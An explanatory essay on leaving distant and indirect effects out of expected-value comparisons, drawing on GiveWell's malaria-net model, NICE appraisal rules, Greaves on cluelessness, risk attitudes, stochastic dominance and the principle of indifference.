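# Leaving distant and indirect effects out of expected-value decisions

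## What a truncated comparison leaves out

Expected value is a standard way to compare options whose outcomes are uncertain. For each option, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A rescue attempt with a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of five lives. Strictly, the sum includes every consequence of the choice, however distant or indirect. Nobody computes the full sum, so everyone who uses expected value truncates it, which means comparing options on some of their consequences and leaving out the rest. People usually defend this by saying that the omitted consequences are about the same whichever option they choose.

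A donor with $1 million can pay for mosquito nets in Uganda or give the money to poor households as cash. GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, estimates in *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) that the money would let about 45,000 more children under five sleep under a net for two years. Malaria kills, directly or indirectly, about 0.64% of children without nets each year, and a net cuts that by 51%, so the nets prevent roughly 294 deaths of children under five, plus another 70 among older children and adults. GiveWell then adds the value of some 80,000 children each earning 0.6% more as adults, for forty years starting ten years after the nets arrive. It raises the total by 38% for effects it estimates only roughly, such as stillbirths prevented and treatment costs saved, and lowers it by 32% because other funders might have paid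 for the same nets. By this calculation, the nets have 15.5 times the value of cash.

GiveWell's calculation leaves out any extra work that healthier adults do in the short term, and the possibility that parents choose to have fewer children when fewer of their children die.

Some of the effects GiveWell does count are surprisingly distant. A remote effect is a consequence far from the choice in time or along the chain of causes, such as the extra wages somebody earns forty years after sleeping under a malaria net. An indirect effect works through other people's reactions or through intermediate events, and it can come quickly, since another funder may move its money the same year. According to an older GiveWell post, its model of malaria nets once left out other funders' reactions, and in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* GiveWell still gives itself only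 5 out of 10 for its work on investigating them. The horizon is the point, usually in time or in number of steps, beyond which consequences do not count. GiveWell's horizon for the income gains from nets is about fifty years.

A comparison can exclude effects by type as well as by when they occur. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth their price. In its 2026 manual, NICE asks for a time horizon long enough to capture every important difference between the treatments. If one of two treatments keeps more patients alive, the analyst has to estimate outcomes for both groups over a lifetime, extrapolating from trials that ended much earlier. A shorter horizon is enough if the treatments have the same effect on mortality and their other differences soon pass. The standard analysis counts health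 effects on patients and, where relevant, on carers, as well as costs to the NHS and to social services. It leaves out lost working time and the fall in crime that may follow from a treatment for drug misuse, however soon they occur.

NICE explains these exclusions by its remit, which is to get the most out of a health and social care budget. It also excludes the cost of treating a patient's unrelated illnesses during the years of life that a treatment adds. A drug that adds ten years surely brings more of those costs than a drug that adds one, so the omission can't be justified on the grounds that the costs are about the same.

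Some truncation is unavoidable, because a choice has consequences far beyond what people can foresee. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that any choice has countless effects, continuing for millennia, that no calculation takes into account. People cannot assign probabilities to events they cannot list. Greaves uses "foreseeable" for effects that people can predict with reasonable confidence. For expected-value purposes, she widens the term to include any effect that people have clear reason to think more likely under one option than another, even if it is very unlikely under both. Foreseeable effects can be indirect or distant in time.

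Other effects are left out for practical reasons. This is why GiveWell concentrates on a programme's most important benefits, according to a guide to its impact estimates (GiveWell, 2021). The older post adds that outsiders can check a simple model more easily, and that this is probably worth more than including many small extra factors. That may well be right, but a judgement about effort is not evidence that the missing factors are equal across programmes.

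The problem also arises for people who think that more than consequences matters in ethics. Greaves notes that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, also sees a potential threat to non-consequentialist frameworks.

### Counted and omitted parts

Call the options A and B. Split the expected value V of each into a counted part C, which enters the comparison, and an omitted part O, which does not. Then:

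V(A) − V(B) = (C(A) − C(B)) + (O(A) − O(B))

Someone who truncates looks only at the first difference on the right. Their ranking is correct exactly when adding the second difference does not change the sign. If A leads on the counted part, A is the better option unless B leads by at least as much on the omitted part. Greaves calls a condition of this kind "non-reversal".

Suppose option A has a counted value of 10 and option B a counted value of 8. If each also has an omitted value of 100, the totals are 110 and 108, and A is still better by 2. But if B's omitted value is 103, the totals are 110 and 111, so B is better. Anyone who compared only the counted values would then choose the wrong option, even though the omitted values differ by only 3%.

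Omitted values of 100 and 103 differ by more than A's lead of 2, though most people would call them similar. For this decision, "similar" has to mean similar relative to the counted difference, so larger omitted values have to match more closely in percentage terms. If they are around 100, a gap of 2% is enough to wipe out A's lead, and if they are around 10,000, a gap of 0.02% is enough. The larger the omitted part of the future is, the less reassuring it is that two futures look much alike, which is a problem for anybody who believes that most of a choice's consequences lie beyond the horizon.

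On the other hand, the comparison doesn't require knowing that the omitted parts are worth about 100. The philosopher Fred Feldman argued that finding out which of two acts has the higher expected value requires estimating the expected value of each, which would be a colossal task. Greaves replies that it is enough to estimate the difference. The equation supports her, since adding a million to both omitted parts doesn't change the difference between the acts.

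A wide lead on the counted effects gives some protection against a reversal by the omitted ones. In the older post, GiveWell says it looks for differences of at least two or three times in cost-effectiveness before treating them as significant, partly because it does not model everything. This is prudent, but a ratio is an odd test of whether omitted effects could change the ranking. If A scores 10 and B scores 4, the ratio is 2.5, but omitted effects of 100 for A and 107 for B would still put B ahead, because the difference of 7 between them exceeds A's lead of 6.

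### What "about the same" can mean

People who say the rest is about the same may be making any of four claims, some of which are much better reasons than others for leaving it out.

People who leave consequences out of a comparison may mean that those consequences would be the same under either option, however things turn out. For example, suppose a hospital can buy the same drug, from the same factory, through either of two suppliers. Whatever the drug does to a patient, it does under either contract, so the hospital's buyer can compare the two prices without knowing any medicine.

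Or they may mean that the omitted consequences are equal in expectation, though the actual consequences could differ enormously. Suppose the omitted parts of A and B are each worth either 0 or 200, with equal probability and independently of each other. Both have an expected value of 100, but their actual values can differ by 200, a hundred times A's counted lead, and one time in four B will turn out to have been the better choice. A's expected value is still higher by 2. Greaves thinks that in many ordinary choices, unforeseeable effects almost certainly account for most of the actual difference between two acts but contribute nothing to the expected difference. She also accepts the uncomfortable implication that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that the act with the higher expected value will have the better consequences.

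A third possibility is that the expected values do differ, but by too little to matter, as J. J. C. Smart held of very distant effects and G. E. Moore had suggested before him. To support this claim, one needs an upper limit on the omitted difference, and that limit has to be lower than the counted difference. One of NICE's procedures depends on such a claim. When a new treatment is likely to give similar health benefits to an existing one, at similar or lower cost, the analyst may compare costs alone. NICE asks analysts to work with values of £25,000 and £35,000 for a quality-adjusted life year, which is a year in full health or its equivalent. At those rates, a saving of £100 per patient is worth between one day and a day and a half of healthy life. Any doctor would consider two treatments equivalent if their benefits differed by two healthy days over a lifetime, yet those two days would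 outweigh the £100. As a check, NICE treats substantial differences in costs that stem from health outcomes, such as the cost of dealing with side effects, as a sign that the health benefits may not be so similar.

Some people say the omitted effects are "about the same" for both options when they don't know whether they are. Suppose option A leads by 2 on the counted effects, and its lead or deficit on the omitted effects could be anything from −5 to +5. The total difference could then be anything from −3 to +7, so the counted lead does not settle which option is better. Someone who assigns probabilities to everything would answer that the omitted difference averages out at zero. That may be true, but it takes a reason to centre the range on zero, and ignorance alone is a doubtful reason.

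Greaves uses the nets to illustrate an unknown difference. A child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may have children, and a fall in child mortality also changes how many children other families have. The effects on everybody else could add up to more than the benefit to the child, and it is unclear whether they are good or bad on balance. The calculation Greaves described covered only the deaths of children under five. GiveWell has since added income and much else, but it still sets aside the question of offsetting births. Some of the missing effects are unrelated to population. *Critiquing GiveWell's model of economic effects from health*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists ways better health might change the incomes of people other than the child who avoided the illness, such as through the spread of ideas or shifts in investment.

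An effect that is equal in expectation across the options and an effect that nobody understands look the same when both are left out of a spreadsheet. GiveWell does explain its exclusions. It leaves out a factor when it is uncertain how to interpret it, expects the impact to be very small, or has accounted for it elsewhere. If GiveWell is right that an impact is very small, the ranking will probably stand, unless the leading option's advantage is even smaller. When a factor is left out because GiveWell is uncertain how to interpret it, there is no similar reason to expect the ranking to stand.

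### Discounting, small probabilities and short-term ethics

Truncation is easy to confuse with giving later welfare less weight. NICE's standard analysis has a time horizon and, as a separate item, a discount rate of 3.5% a year on costs and health effects. At that rate a healthy year gained 40 years from now counts for about a quarter of one gained today, but it does count. A healthy year beyond the horizon counts for nothing, and an analyst can set the horizon without holding any view about what such a year is worth. Conversely, someone who cares about the year 2500 exactly as much as about this one may still have to truncate, because she cannot tell what her choice will do to it. (Planning methods in computer science often discount later rewards too, and a reward that has shrunk is likewise still in the sum.)

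One could also hold that later consequences do not affect what is right. In *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, Hajek considers an appeal to short-term, not-too-specific consequences as one of three ways to rescue objective consequentialism, roughly the view that the rightness of an act depends on its actual consequences. If only short-term consequences mattered, choosing A's total of 110 over 111 would be no mistake, provided that A led in the short term. People who truncate in the ordinary way grant that it would be a mistake, but they expect that the omitted part would not have changed the ranking.

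Ignoring very small probabilities is a different policy from leaving out unforeseeable effects. Someone who follows it drops any outcome whose chance falls below a threshold, say one in a million, however soon the outcome would come. Under Greaves's definition, such an outcome still counts as foreseeable if the choice clearly shifts its odds. Suppose A leads B by 10 to 8 on counted effects, but choosing A also adds a one-in-two-million chance of a disaster worth −20 million, an expected loss of 10. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities still picks A, while someone who leaves out only unforeseeable effects counts the loss, which lowers A's score to 0, and picks B.

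## Effects that are the same whichever option is chosen

The safest reason for leaving something out of a comparison is that it will be there whichever option one picks. Call this shared part S. Then

(C(A) + S) − (C(B) + S) = C(A) − C(B)

and nobody has to know what S is worth. A donor choosing between nets and cash needs no opinion on whether the twentieth century was good on balance.

Effects that two acts share cancel when their expected values are compared, which is why Greaves could reject Feldman's conclusion that people know even less about which of two acts has the higher expected value than about which would actually turn out better. Suppose one act saves three lives and another saves two, and the value of everything else, which is the same either way, could be anywhere between minus a trillion and plus a trillion lives saved. Nobody could estimate either total to within a billion.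 But an error of five billion about everything else changes both totals equally, so the difference between them is still one life. If two analysts estimated the totals separately, they would make different errors, and the difference between their results would be uninformative. Where the acts' effects are not shared, one still has to estimate the difference, which can be hard.

The subtraction relies on three assumptions. The values of different consequences must add up, so that S contributes as much alongside C(A) as alongside C(B). The chooser must be risk-neutral, ranking options by expected value alone and so being indifferent between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. And S must not depend on the choice. If all three hold, the subtraction works however uncertain S is, even if S rises and falls with C(A), because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

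It is easy to mistake an effect that depends on the choice for one that is the same under every option, and people's reactions are often mistaken in this way. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* describes a choice between two bets on a coin that Smith is about to toss. The small bet wins 1 on tails and loses 1 on heads, and the big bet wins or loses 2. If the coin were fair whichever bet was chosen, both bets would have an expected value of 0. But Smith is a friend, and if he learns of the big bet he will toss a coin that lands tails two times in three. The big bet is then worth 2/3, while the small bet, which Smith never hears about, is still worth 0.

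### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage made a related idea, the sure-thing principle, part of the foundations of decision theory. According to this principle, if two options lead to the same outcome in some circumstances, the choice between them should not depend on what that outcome is. For example, a town choosing between two equally expensive flood barriers can ignore the years in which the river stays low.

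In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people break the principle. In a common version, the chooser draws one of 100 tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| P′ | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Q′ | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

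Many people prefer P to Q, and many of the same people prefer Q′ to P′. Yet P and Q pay the same on the last 89 tickets, as do P′ and Q′. On the first eleven tickets, P pays the same as P′, and Q pays the same as Q′. Anyone who ignores the last 89 tickets therefore has to choose either P and P′ or Q and Q′. The expected payoff of Q is $390,000 higher than that of P, and the difference between Q′ and P′ is the same.

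Assigning different utilities to the dollar amounts does not make the popular pattern consistent with expected utility, because expected utility also adds up the tickets one by one, and the shared tickets contribute equally to both sides. People who defend the pattern say that P comes with a guarantee. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing Q has given up a certain million, whereas someone who draws it after choosing Q′ would probably have won nothing anyway. Some theories, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, allow for this difference. If they are right, a scenario in which both options end the same way can still affect which option is better, so it isn't safe to drop it unexamined.

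### Attitudes to risk

Even people who accept the sure-thing principle can't always ignore an amount that both options add to every outcome. The principle only lets them ignore circumstances in which the options lead to the same outcome.

Someone who maximises the expected square root of value is cautious, because each extra unit adds less to her score than the one before. Suppose she can have a sure 4 or an even chance of 0 or 10. If nothing else is at stake, the sure 4 scores √4 = 2 and the gamble scores half of √10, which is 1.58, so she takes the 4. If every outcome also includes a shared 100, the safe option scores √104 = 10.198 and the gamble scores the average of √100 and √110, which is 10.244, so she should gamble. The 100 is certain and identical under both options, yet leaving it out would lead her to the wrong choice by her own standard. A shared 2.25 makes her indifferent, and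 any larger shared amount favours the gamble.

The square-root curve bends sharply near 0 and is almost straight between 100 and 110. The gamble is worth a sure 2.5 to her on its own, but 4.94 when added to 100, which is almost its expected value of 5.

Exponential utility avoids the problem. If u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more caution, then adding a shared amount w gives

u(x + w) = e^(−aw) × u(x)

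The shared amount multiplies every utility by the same positive number, so the ranking doesn't change. With a = 0.1, the sure 4 has an expected utility of −0.670 and the gamble −0.684, and the sure 4 ranks higher with or without the extra 100. An uncertain background also cancels if it is independent of the gamble.

Suppose instead that the shared effect isn't independent of the gamble. A coin toss decides the gamble, which pays 0 on heads and 10 on tails, and whichever option the chooser picks, she also holds an insurance policy that pays 10 on heads. If she gambles, she is certain to end up with 10, which scores −0.368, while the sure 4 leaves her with either 4 or 14, which scores −0.458. The policy switches her choice from the sure 4 to the gamble, even though it is the same under both options. A risk-neutral person could have ignored the policy, since it adds 5 to both expected values.

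Exponential utility also has the drawback of implying preferences that few people have. With a = 0.1, the chooser would prefer a sure 7 to a gamble with a 50% chance of any prize, however large, and a 50% chance of nothing. She would have this preference however much she already had.

Risk neutrality may be easier to defend, at least in ethics. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao finds that the usual arguments for maximising expected moral value do not support it over risk-averse alternatives, and offers a new argument. Each decision belongs to a longer series, and all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that everyone chose the option with the highest expected value throughout the series. To the extent that the whole series should guide each decision, people should ignore risk. I expect this to persuade someone making hundreds of modest grants more than someone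 making one enormous decision.

### Value that does not add up

On some views about what makes a world good, we cannot subtract the part of the outcome that is the same under every option. Suppose the value of a population is its average welfare, and we must decide whether to add one person at welfare 5. If nine other people have an average of 4, the newcomer raises the average to 4.1, but if the nine have an average of 6, the newcomer lowers it to 5.9. We need to know how well off the nine are to tell whether the addition is good or bad, even though the choice does not affect them. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that, on such a view, research into the lives of ancient Egyptians could bear on whether to have a child today.

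If total welfare is what counts, the newcomer adds 5 in either case. The average view gives the same ranking as the total view when both options lead to the same number of people. A hospital deciding how to treat its existing patients would therefore not have this problem, unless the treatments change how many people there will be.

Subtracting shared effects works only if the theory of value meets a condition that Tarsney (2018) states in *Exceeding Expectations*. If two outcomes have one component in common, comparing the components that differ must be enough to tell which outcome is better. The average view does not meet this condition. The condition concerns how outcomes rank, so it does not presuppose that value comes in natural units, though adding up values requires some further technical conditions.

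### When the shared part is large and uncertain

In the square-root example, a shared 100 led a cautious person to prefer the gamble with the higher expected value. A large and uncertain background can lead nearly everyone to prefer the option with the higher expected value. The argument needs only the weak principle that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of how people ought to choose, including Buchak's, that conflicts with this principle.

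Tarsney's basic example is a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. On its own, the gamble does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain not to cause a death. But total value also includes the background, which is the value of everything the choice does not affect, and the chooser is very uncertain about it. For any level of total value x, the gamble raises the total to x or above if it succeeds and the background is within the two units below x. It lowers the total below x if it fails and the background is within the one unit above x. Since success and failure are equally likely, the gamble improves the chance of reaching x if the background is more likely to fall in the two units below x than in the one unit above. This will be true if the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two within any three units,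 and a sufficiently spread-out background can meet this condition everywhere. The gamble then gives a better chance than doing nothing of reaching every level of total value.

Tarsney also varies the chance of saving two lives while keeping the 50% chance of a death. The gamble has the higher expected value once the chance of success exceeds 25%. If the background is 95% likely to lie within 500 lives of zero and has exponential tails, the gamble becomes dominant at about 25.2%, and even the most timid chooser then has to accept it. The gap is proportionally much larger for long shots. With a prize of 2,000 lives, the gamble has the higher expected value once the chance of success exceeds 0.025%, but it becomes dominant only at about 0.3%. For any given background, there is some probability so small that no prize is big enough to make the gamble dominant over saving one life for certain.

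When cautious people take into account background effects that are the same whichever option they choose, they rank ordinary gambles almost as a risk-neutral person who ignores those effects would.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) prove in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that whenever one gamble has a higher expected value than another, adding some independent background risk to both makes it stochastically dominant. For example, a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 dominate not playing. They consider a risk of that size plausible, given sources such as unemployment or changing house prices.

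The theorem also restricts who can subtract a shared background. Suppose someone assigns a value to every gamble, never values a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it, and values two independent gambles together at the sum of their separate values. Let X have a higher expected value than Y, and let Z be an independent background that makes X + Z dominate Y + Z. This person then values X + Z at least as much as Y + Z, and subtracting the value of Z shows that they value X at least as much as Y. If they value a sure 1 at 1, it follows that they value every gamble at its expected value. Exponential utility also allows the subtraction, but only when the background multiplies every utility by a finite number. If the background's tails are thick enough, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, so exponential utility can't rank them.

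Most people do not seem to take their background risks into account. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) calculate that taking an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500 dominates declining it for anyone whose wealth has exponential tails and a standard deviation of about $10,000. Somebody with $100,000 in an American share index fund faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. Yet in an earlier study that they cite, 71% of a bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, turned down that gamble when asked hypothetically. They probably judged it in isolation. Mu and colleagues also cite Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker's result that people who judge gambles one at a time will be led to a combination of choices that another combination dominates, unless they have exponential utility or are neutral about risk.

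If the background probability falls faster than exponentially in the lower tail, as it does under a normal distribution, then for low enough x, the one unit above x holds more probability than the two units below it, so the gamble makes the very worst totals slightly more likely. Mu and colleagues avoid this for money by assuming that a person's wealth can't fall below some floor. For the total value of the world, Tarsney argues that thick tails are hard to avoid. Nobody knows how many beings the universe contains or how well they live, and one prior from cosmology makes the probability density of a volume V proportional to V^(−5/3), which falls far more slowly than an exponential. Even a small credence in a thick-tailed distribution makes the tails of one's overall distribution thick. The argument wouldn't apply for someone who thinks there is a limit to how good or bad a world can be, and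 Tarsney admits to having little to say about infinite universes.

Tarsney uses an example to defend the seemingly absurd claim that uncertainty about distant galaxies could affect whether to take a gamble on Earth. Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Tarsney then gives him a magic box that will later add or take away a random number of happy years, typically in the thousands, whichever option he chooses. The gamble now gives Methuselah a better chance of getting at least 100 happy years in total, and the same is true for any other number. He can no longer defend the safe option by saying that it guarantees him 100 years. I find this convincing, although it depends on adding the years from the box and the years from the choice into one total.

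### Options that have no expected value

The box's number comes from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so thick that it has no expected value. Neither of Methuselah's options therefore has an expected total. He can still compare them by subtracting one total from the other before taking the expectation, because the box adds the same number to both and that number cancels. The long shot leaves him 1,400 years better off with probability 0.1 and 100 years worse off with probability 0.9, an expected gain of 50 years.

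The philosopher Mark Colyvan made a general rule of this in *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008). As Meacham sets it out, one takes each possible state of the world s, finds how much better option A would do than option B in that state, multiplies by the state's probability and adds up the results:

REU(A, B) = Σ P(s) × (u(A, s) − u(B, s))

If the sum is positive, A is better than B. When both options have finite expected values and the states do not depend on the choice, the rule ranks the options the same way as ordinary expected value.

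Its best-known use is the Pasadena game. A fair coin is tossed until it lands tails, and if this takes n tosses the player receives (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n. With one toss the player gains 2, with two the player loses 2, with three the player gains 8/3, and with four the player loses 4. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which adds up to about 0.69 in this order. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so adding the same terms in a different order can produce any total. Nothing about the game makes one order the correct one, so it has no expected value.

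The Altadena game uses the same coin as the Pasadena game and pays exactly 1 more in every case. It is obviously better, but neither game has an expected value, so a rule that compares expected values cannot favour it. The standard axioms of decision theory don't settle the matter either. In *Complex Expectations*, Hajek and Nover report Terrence Fine's result that the axioms are consistent with any finite values for the two games, so someone could value Altadena below Pasadena without violating them. Colyvan's rule does favour Altadena, because the difference in payoff is 1 in every state and the probability-weighted sum of the differences is therefore 1.

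Meacham points out that the rule requires the states to be equally probable under both options, so it gives no answer in the case of Smith's coin, where ordinary expected value easily gives the right one. The rule also fails if Altadena and Pasadena use different coins. The two games still have the same prizes and odds as before, but a large loss in one can now coincide with a large gain in the other. The positive and negative state-by-state differences then each add up to infinity, so they have no definite total. Instead of matching outcomes by state, Meacham proposes listing each game's outcomes from worst to best and comparing those at the same point in the probability ranking. Altadena then comes out ahead by 1 again.

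Colyvan's rule also doesn't determine whether playing Pasadena is better than doing nothing, because subtracting zero from every payoff leaves the same troublesome series. Meacham regards this as a milder fault, because it isn't obvious what the right answer would be. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran showed that the game has a "weak expectation" of 0.69, meaning that over enough plays the average winnings are very likely to be close to that figure. That might be a reason to play. But *Making Do Without Expectations* contains a proof that some similar games lack even a weak expectation.

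## Effects that fade or balance out

Buying malaria nets and handing out cash have different effects, and those differences may continue for as long as there are people. A comparison can leave out effects that are the same for both options, but anyone who leaves out effects that differ needs another reason. Philosophers have suggested that such effects shrink with time, that the good ones cancel the bad ones, or that people have no reason to expect them to favour either option.

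### Ripples on a pond

In 1973, J. J. C. Smart compared very remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond after someone drops in a stone. He thought such consequences soon approach zero, so people don't normally need to consider them.

Greaves quotes a fuller argument that G. E. Moore gave in 1903. Moore argued that as time passes, events depend less on any particular act and more on circumstances that would have been the same anyway. An act's immediate effects are large changes in a small area, but its later effects are trifling changes spread over a wide area. Moore thought that most things of great importance are large changes concentrated in a small area. He concluded that the later effects of two acts are unlikely to differ by enough to outweigh an obvious difference in their immediate effects. Moore was more cautious than Smart, and mostly said only that people need some such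 argument if they want to claim that any act is even probably right.

Spreading an effect over more people does not reduce its total. Taking one minute from each of a million people takes away almost two years in all. Moore could reply that such tiny losses hardly matter, but anyone who adds up value across people has to count them.

An effect also has to fade fast. If a benefit halves with each generation, everything after the first generation adds up to as much as the first generation's benefit. If the benefit is instead 1 in the first generation, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, it still shrinks towards zero, but the total reaches about 7.5 after a thousand generations and eventually exceeds any number.

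Greaves's main objection is that the actual effects of most acts don't fade. Suppose somebody stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them reach every place slightly earlier or later than they otherwise would have. They delay or hurry other people, who do the same to others, and some of these people were going to conceive a child that day. A difference of a few seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is conceived. The difference between helping and walking on then includes everything this child does and everything the other child would have done. Much of it will matter more than one safe crossing. The child also changes other people's timing, so the number of changed identities grows with each generation.

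Derek Parfit had already argued that trivial acts change who comes to exist. He is better known for asking whether a policy can be bad for people who would never have existed without it, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. The argument that an act's effects don't fade like ripples doesn't depend on the answer, because the two possible children would have treated the people around them differently even if their lives had been equally happy.

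Moore may still be partly right, since the broad features of the next century, such as its climate and technology, probably don't depend on whether one old lady gets help crossing the street. But for the ripple argument to work, everything that does change would have to add up to less than the value of helping her. That is hard to believe, because the people living in a world where she gets help would increasingly differ from those in a world where she doesn't.

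### Good and bad effects that cancel

Somebody could accept that later effects are large and still expect the good ones to offset the bad. The economist Tyler Cowen considers this an adequate answer, at least for acts with big immediate effects. The philosopher Dale Dorsey also finds it plausible, although he concedes there is no evidence for it.

Greaves answers with the theory of random walks. Imagine that each later effect of choosing A over B adds 1 to the value of the world or takes 1 away, with equal probability and independently of the others. For a large number of effects n, the average distance of the total from zero is about

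√(2n/π)

which is 8 after 100 effects, 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million. After 10,000 effects, a typical result is 5,040 steps one way and 4,960 the other. More than 99% of the effects have cancelled, but what remains is still 80 times as large as a single effect. If A's lead on the counted effects is worth 10 steps, the chance that the omitted total lies within 10 of zero is only about 9%. A longer future makes this chance smaller.

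Cancellation may appeal to people because they are thinking of averages. If effects add up like the steps of a random walk, the remainder falls from 8% of the number of effects to 0.8% and then to 0.08% as the walk gets longer. An insurer can rely on this because it wants to know the average claim per customer, but someone comparing two acts needs the total, which tends to grow with the number of effects.

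Real effects aren't independent, and this usually pushes their total further from zero. A person who is cruel at 20 is more likely to be cruel at 40, so the effects of that person's existence tend to add up instead of cancelling. Later effects do sometimes undo earlier ones, as when a new shop opens where an old one has closed, but the total would stay close to zero only if this happened to nearly everything an act affects.

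### Balanced in expectation

Greaves accepts that unforeseen effects reverse the ranking of options by actual consequences in about half of all cases. She claims only that these effects leave the ranking by expected value unchanged, and she argues for this in six steps.

1. People should compare A and B by expected value, using their credences (degrees of belief) at the time of the choice.
2. Take two possible futures, E1 and E2, that might result from the choice in ways nobody can foresee. Perhaps A would lead to E1 and B to E2, or perhaps A would lead to E2 and B to E1.
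3. The chooser has no reason to think one of these arrangements more likely than the other.
4. Without such a reason, she must give them equal credence.
5. The pair then contributes nothing to the expected difference between A and B, because ½(V(E1) − V(E2)) + ½(V(E2) − V(E1)) = 0.
6. The same is true of every other pair of unforeseeable effects, so the foreseeable effects alone determine which act has the higher expected value.

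Helping an old lady across the road could lead, through some chain of meetings and births, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But for every such story there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her has that result. Greaves calls this ignorance simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless, unlike complex cluelessness, where people have specific reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them.

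Suppose option A beats option B by 1 on the counted effects, and the difference between their omitted effects (A's minus B's) is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1,000. A turns out better overall if the omitted difference is above −1, which has a probability of 0.5004. A's expected advantage is still exactly 1, because the expected omitted difference is 0.

An expected advantage that changes the odds by only 0.04 of a percentage point adds up over many choices. If somebody makes 10,000 independent choices like this one and always picks the act that is ahead on the effects she counted, she has a 54% chance of doing better overall than if she had always picked the other. With a million choices, her chance rises to 84%.

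Another reason to choose A doesn't depend on repetition or on being neutral about risk. Suppose E1 and E2 stand for everything omitted. If we give equal credence to each arrangement and its reverse, A and B have the same chance of every possible omitted future. Since A's counted effects are certain to be better by 1, A has a better chance than B of reaching any given total. A therefore stochastically dominates B, so even a very cautious person should choose it.

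This argument requires the credences to be balanced very precisely. Suppose the omitted difference is either +1,000 or −1,000. At even odds, it contributes nothing. If the chance of −1,000 is 50.05% and the chance of +1,000 is 49.95%, it contributes −1, which cancels A's lead. Observing that the odds are roughly even is not enough, so the argument relies heavily on step 4.

### The principle of indifference

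The philosopher James Lenman rejected this kind of reasoning in a 2000 article. As Greaves presents it, his objection is to the principle of indifference, according to which a rational person gives equal credence to mutually exclusive possibilities when her evidence favors none of them over the others. Step 4 relies on some version of this principle, and Lenman thinks the principle is false.

If he is right, it is hard to criticise someone who has no reason to favour either arrangement but is 90% confident in the one where A leads to the better future. If the two futures differ in value by 1,000, she assigns A an expected advantage of 800 from the unforeseen effects alone, and someone else with the same evidence could assign that advantage to B.

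The usual objection to the principle is that it gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities, which is known as the problem of multiple partitions. For example, a friend is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each book has a cover of a single colour. Dividing the possibilities into red and not red suggests a credence of 1/2 in red, but Greaves points out that dividing them into red, green, blue, yellow and any other colour suggests 1/5.

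Perhaps neither way of dividing up the colours is natural, since nothing settles whether turquoise is a separate colour. The principle might then give no answer about the book. Quantities that vary continuously are more troublesome, because they often have several natural descriptions. Suppose a drive of 100 kilometres takes between one and two hours. If every duration in that range is equally likely, the chance that the drive takes less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But the average speed must be between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour, and if every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance that the drive takes less than an hour and a half is 2/3.

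Many philosophers have concluded that the principle must be abandoned. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson objects to a version about people's uncertainty over who or where they are, but his two complaints apply more widely. The first is that such principles lead to incoherent views in paradoxical cases. The second is that adopting them usually means confusing uncertainty with risk by treating unknown odds as if they were known. The second complaint would remain even if somebody found the right way to divide up every set of possibilities.

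Greaves replies that the paradoxes refute only a fully general principle. Almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation, so a restricted version could still be true. She admits that nobody knows how to state the restrictions, but she thinks people can recognise clear cases without them, such as the toss of a coin they know nothing about except that it has two sides. She adds that doctors use a form of indifference when they interpret medical trials, because they start from "flat" prior credences, which favour no result in advance. A person who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice.

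The coin is a better example than the trials. Results from a thousand patients will overwhelm most people's prior credences, flat or not, so a patient can trust a large trial without thinking that rationality requires a flat prior. Someone deciding whether to help the old lady has no comparable data about the 22nd century.

Unlike the book example, Greaves's argument avoids the problem of multiple partitions, provided that the counterpart stories really are equally plausible. Splitting "not red" into green, blue and yellow adds possibilities on one side only, whereas splitting the future E1, however finely, adds equally many to both sides, because each story in which A leads to one of the more detailed futures has a counterpart in which B leads to it.

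### Do the stories really mirror each other?

Friederich thinks exact equality is too strict a requirement, even in the old lady's case. Helping her makes it more likely that five years later the helper will have become her friend, met her children or fallen in love with her son. He proposes a weaker test, under which a chooser faces simple cluelessness if they have no reason to think that either act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better than the other's.

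This is closer to how people think, but makes it harder to justify leaving the effects out. In the example with stakes of 1,000, a shift of 0.05 percentage points was enough to cancel A's lead, and few people would call that a substantial tendency. The chooser could reply that she has no idea which way the small shifts go, so they average out at zero. She would then be applying the principle of indifference again, this time to the shifts.

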